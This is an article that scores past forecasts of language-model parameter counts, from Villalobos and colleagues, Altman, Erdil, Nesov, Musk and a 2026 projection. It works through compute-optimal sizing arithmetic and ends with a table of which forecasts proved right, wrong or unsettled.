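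The 2022 paper "Machine Learning Model Sizes and the Parameter Gap" predicted that the scarcity of language models with 20 to 70 billion parameters would end within a couple of years, and it did. Meta's first Llama family, whose largest model had 65 billion parameters, came out in February 2023, and the 40-billion-parameter Falcon followed in May. The paper also predicted that smaller notable models would stop competing on a task once a much larger one had greatly outperformed them. This was wrong, since Llama 3 70B roughly matched the original GPT-4. Finally, it predicted that dense models beyond 10 trillion parameters would probably require bigger supercomputers, links between supercomputers or memory outside the GPUs. This remains untested, because no developer is known to have trained a leading model of that kind.

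### Altman's remark about giant models

People often cite a remark Altman made at an MIT event in April 2023 as a forecast that models would shrink. He said, "I think we're at the end of the era where it's going ..."

AIwire's *Sam Altman Debunks GPT-5 Rumors, Shifts Focus to Improving Existing Models* reports that Altman wanted OpenAI to concentrate on making its models more capable quickly. "If there's some reason that parameter count should decrease over time," Altman said, the company would let it, and it would also combine several smaller models if that worked better. Altman conceded that "maybe parameter count will trend up for sure", according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI chief says age of giant AI models is ending*. Altman was therefore forecasting that size would stop being the main route to better models, without committing OpenAI to smaller ones.

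The press made Altman's forecast sound more definite. Meyer (2023), in *OpenAI's Sam Altman says giant A.I. models are over*, declared that ever-bigger models were not the future before explaining Altman's reasoning. VentureBeat announced that the era of unlimited data, computing and model size was ending. This was wrong about computing, since Epoch AI estimates that Grok 3, released less than two years later, took 22 times as much training compute as GPT-4.

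Altman gave no date or number when he said the era of very large models was ending, so his prediction can't be scored exactly. It held up well for the next year and a half, as GPT-4o and o1 showed, but the era was not over. In February 2025 OpenAI apparently returned to a bigger pretraining run with GPT-4.5, and other companies have since released or announced models with several trillion parameters.

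### Erdil's two predictions

In December 2024 Erdil expected models to stop shrinking, because he thought developers could switch from OpenAI's scaling law to DeepMind's only once and demand was unlikely to grow as suddenly as it had after GPT-4. He gave an 80% chance that most next-generation models would have more parameters than GPT-4, and thought these models would probably arrive in the first half of 2025. He also gave a 60% chance that the largest models would then grow less than tenfold in size over three years.

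Scoring the first prediction requires knowing which models count as next-generation and how large they are. Erdil named GPT-5 and Claude 4 as examples. Musk says Grok 4, released at about the same time, has 3 trillion parameters, well above GPT-4's reported 1.8 trillion. A commenter on the LessWrong post *My picture of the present in AI* infers that Claude Opus 4 has about 3 trillion, based on the memory of the chips Anthropic probably used to serve it. A commenter on *Reevaluating AI 2027* mentions Musk's claim that Opus has 5 trillion, but Musk runs a competitor and may not know. Estimates for GPT-5 range from 300 billion to 3 trillion.

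If only these three models count and the figures for Grok and Opus are accurate, Erdil's prediction was correct whatever the size of GPT-5. Including Google's Gemini, whose size is unknown, or open-weight models such as Kimi K2, which has 1 trillion parameters, could change the result. The prediction is probably correct for the largest American models, but nobody outside the companies can confirm it.

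A reliable ranking of models by size would show whether a model is larger than GPT-4, even without exact sizes. *Inferring the Size of Large Language Models From Popular Text Memorization* (2026) estimates models' sizes from how well they remember well-known texts. It also tests which of two models is larger, using all 342 ordered pairs of 19 dense models with known sizes. For mixture-of-experts models, it estimates only a lower bound. A reliable lower bound above 1.8 trillion parameters would show that a model is larger than GPT-4, but a lower bound below that would not show whether it is larger or smaller.

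The second prediction runs until about the middle of 2028 and, starting from 3 trillion parameters, fails only if a leading model reaches 30 trillion. Tenfold growth in three years is about 2.2-fold a year. The largest open-weight models grew faster, at about 2.6-fold a year between July 2024 and July 2026. The closed models may have grown more slowly. If Thompson's estimate of 5 trillion for Claude Opus 4.6 is right, the largest known or estimated size rose 1.7-fold between February 2025 and February 2026, from 3 trillion to 5 trillion.

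Nesov wrote in *Vladimir Nesov's Shortform* that OpenAI would probably have to keep the relatively small GPT-5 as its flagship until it had enough of Nvidia's 72-chip racks, in mid to late 2026. OpenAI's pretraining loss began falling rapidly in early 2026, a few months before Nesov's date. This roughly fits the forecast, but OpenAI hasn't published the newer models' sizes.

Musk said in November 2025 that xAI's Grok 5 would have 6 trillion parameters, but nobody can check this forecast until the company releases the model, which is already months late.

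### A projection to 2031

One outside projection from 2026 is much higher, putting the largest models at 10 trillion parameters in 2026, 240 trillion in 2028 and 1,400 trillion in 2031. Each figure is the compute-optimal model size for three months of training on the estimated number of chips a leading company can spare that year.

For 2026 it assumes 200,000 H100 chips running at 40% of their peak speed, which gives 1.3 × 10²⁷ FLOP. With 120 training tokens per active parameter, the compute C for a model with N active parameters is:

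C = 6 × N × 120N = 720N²

N is therefore the square root of C/720, or 1.3 trillion. At a sparsity ratio of 8, the model has about 10 trillion parameters in total.

The projection for 2028 assumes 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP, a sparsity ratio of 30 and 240 tokens per active parameter. The best model would then have 3.7 trillion active parameters and train on about 900 trillion tokens, but the projection allows for only 200 trillion distinct tokens, a 4.5-fold shortage. It splits the shortage evenly by making the model 2.1 times larger (the square root of 4.5) and training on the text 2.1 times. This gives 7.9 trillion active parameters and 240 trillion total parameters. In 2031 the shortage is about 15-fold, so the same rule makes the model almost four times larger.

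The assumed compute may be much too high, at least for most leading models. Kaplan has said that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP. Using 10²⁶ FLOP in the formula for 2026 lowers the result to about 370 billion active parameters and 3 trillion in total.

The table also shows what happens if the later budgets are too high by the same factor of 13. The later results change more because model size grows faster with compute (C) when text is scarce, as C^0.75 instead of C^0.5 under the projection's rule.

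| Year | Assumed compute (FLOP) | Sparsity ratio | Active parameters | Total parameters | Total with 13 times less compute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 1.3 × 10²⁷ | 8 | 1.3 trillion | 10 trillion | 3 trillion |
| 2028 | 2 × 10²⁸ | 30 | 7.9 trillion | 240 trillion | 35 trillion |
| 2031 | 2.2 × 10²⁹ | 30 | 48 trillion | 1,400 trillion | 210 trillion |

The forecast also depends on the sparsity ratio. If the ratio stayed at 8 in 2028, the original compute budget would give a model of about 75 trillion parameters instead of 240 trillion. At a ratio of 30, even 10²⁶ FLOP in 2026 would be enough for a model of about 8 trillion parameters.

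The 10-trillion figure for 2026 could still be right if a few runs were much larger. The commenter on *My picture of the present in AI* guesses that Claude Mythos has 10 trillion parameters, but that guess is also based on the capacity of the available hardware, so it is weak confirmation. Kimi K3, the largest of the leading open-weight models, has only 2.8 trillion.

The forecasts for 2028 and 2031 also depend on there being customers for such models. By a related estimate, the 240-trillion-parameter model might cost $33 per million input tokens and $165 per million output tokens, about four times the current prices of Claude Fable 5.2. The projection shows what hardware might allow, but companies may earn more from smaller models.

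### Where the errors came from

The highest forecasts extended a trend from a period when few people used language models and developers chose sizes mainly with training in mind, giving little thought to the cost of use. In 2022, Villalobos and colleagues cited an estimate that about 90% of machine-learning computation went to running models. But papers described training hardware in detail and rarely mentioned serving hardware, so the researchers inferred that developers gave serving little weight. One exception was the research collective EleutherAI, which told them it had limited a model to 20 billion parameters partly so that it would fit on one GPU. ChatGPT came out four months after their paper, and serving costs became a central concern for the leading companies.

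Some forecasters and journalists also treated compute and size as the same thing. Grok 3 took about 1,500 times as much training compute as GPT-3, by Epoch AI's estimate, but has only 17 times as many parameters, by Musk's figure. A forecaster who predicted the compute perfectly and assumed that size would grow in proportion would have overestimated the number of parameters by a factor of more than 80. Even DeepMind's square-root rule would have given a 38-fold increase. Some people who reacted to Altman's remark made the opposite mistake and took smaller models as a sign that training budgets had stopped growing.

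Most forecasts of AI capability were too low, while the boldest forecasts of model size were far too high. Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026) and concluded that almost everyone had expected too little progress.

Sparse designs caused errors in both directions. In *GPT-4 Specs*, an online discussion of GPT-4's size, one commenter used scaling laws and Epoch AI's estimate of the model's training compute to infer about 400 billion parameters, with a range of 100 billion to 1 trillion. The method was reasonable for a dense model. Epoch AI's current estimate of 2.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP and the rule of 20 tokens per parameter give about 420 billion. But if the leaks are right, GPT-4 has more than four times that many parameters in total and only about half that many active ones.

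Counting sparse and dense models together can also distort a trend. Villalobos and colleagues found that the largest language models seemed to shrink between 2020 and 2022, but this was due to two early mixture-of-experts models with very high total parameter counts. Without them, the trend was flat.

### Scores

| Forecast | Made | What would settle it | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huang: multi-trillion-parameter models in 2022 | April 2021 | A published model | Right only for experimental sparse models |
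| Huang: more than 100 trillion by 2023 | April 2021 | A leading model of that size | Wrong |
| Feldman: about 100 trillion for GPT-4 | August 2021 | GPT-4's size | Wrong by a factor of about 56, going by leaks |
| Kokotajlo: half a trillion in 2023 | August 2021 | Size of the largest leading models | Too low for total parameters, too high for active ones, going by leaks |
| Kokotajlo: nothing substantially bigger in 2024 | August 2021 | Sizes of the 2024 models | Probably right for leading models released that year |
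| Kokotajlo: trillions by 2025 | August 2021 | Sizes of the 2025 models | Right, by Musk's figure for Grok 4 |
| Gwern: PaLM remains the largest dense model | 2022 | A larger dense model | Right so far, among leading models known to be dense |
| Villalobos and colleagues: the gap between 20 and 70 billion closes | July 2022 | New models in that range | Right |
| Villalobos and colleagues: smaller models stop competing after a jump in size | July 2022 | Test scores of smaller models | Wrong |
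| Villalobos and colleagues: dense models above 10 trillion need new hardware arrangements | July 2022 | An attempt to train one | Untested |
| Commenter on *GPT-4 Specs*: about 400 billion for GPT-4 | 2023 | GPT-4's size | Wrong for total parameters, going by leaks |
| Altman: the era of giant models is ending | April 2023 | Sizes of later leading models | Probably right until late 2024, doubtful since |
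| Erdil: most next-generation models exceed GPT-4 (80%) | December 2024 | Sizes of GPT-5, Claude 4 and their rivals | Impossible to settle, probably right for the largest American models |
| Erdil: less than tenfold growth in the next three years (60%) | December 2024 | Largest sizes in 2025 and 2028 | Open |
| Nesov: OpenAI keeps the smaller GPT-5 as flagship until mid to late 2026 | After GPT-5's release | Sizes of OpenAI's 2026 models | Impossible to settle |
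| Musk: 6 trillion for Grok 5 | November 2025 | Grok 5's size | Open, and xAI missed the planned release date |
| Outside projection: 10 trillion in 2026 | 2026 | Size of the largest closed model | Impossible to settle |
| Outside projection: 240 trillion in 2028 and 1.4 quadrillion in 2031 | 2026 | Sizes in those years | Open |
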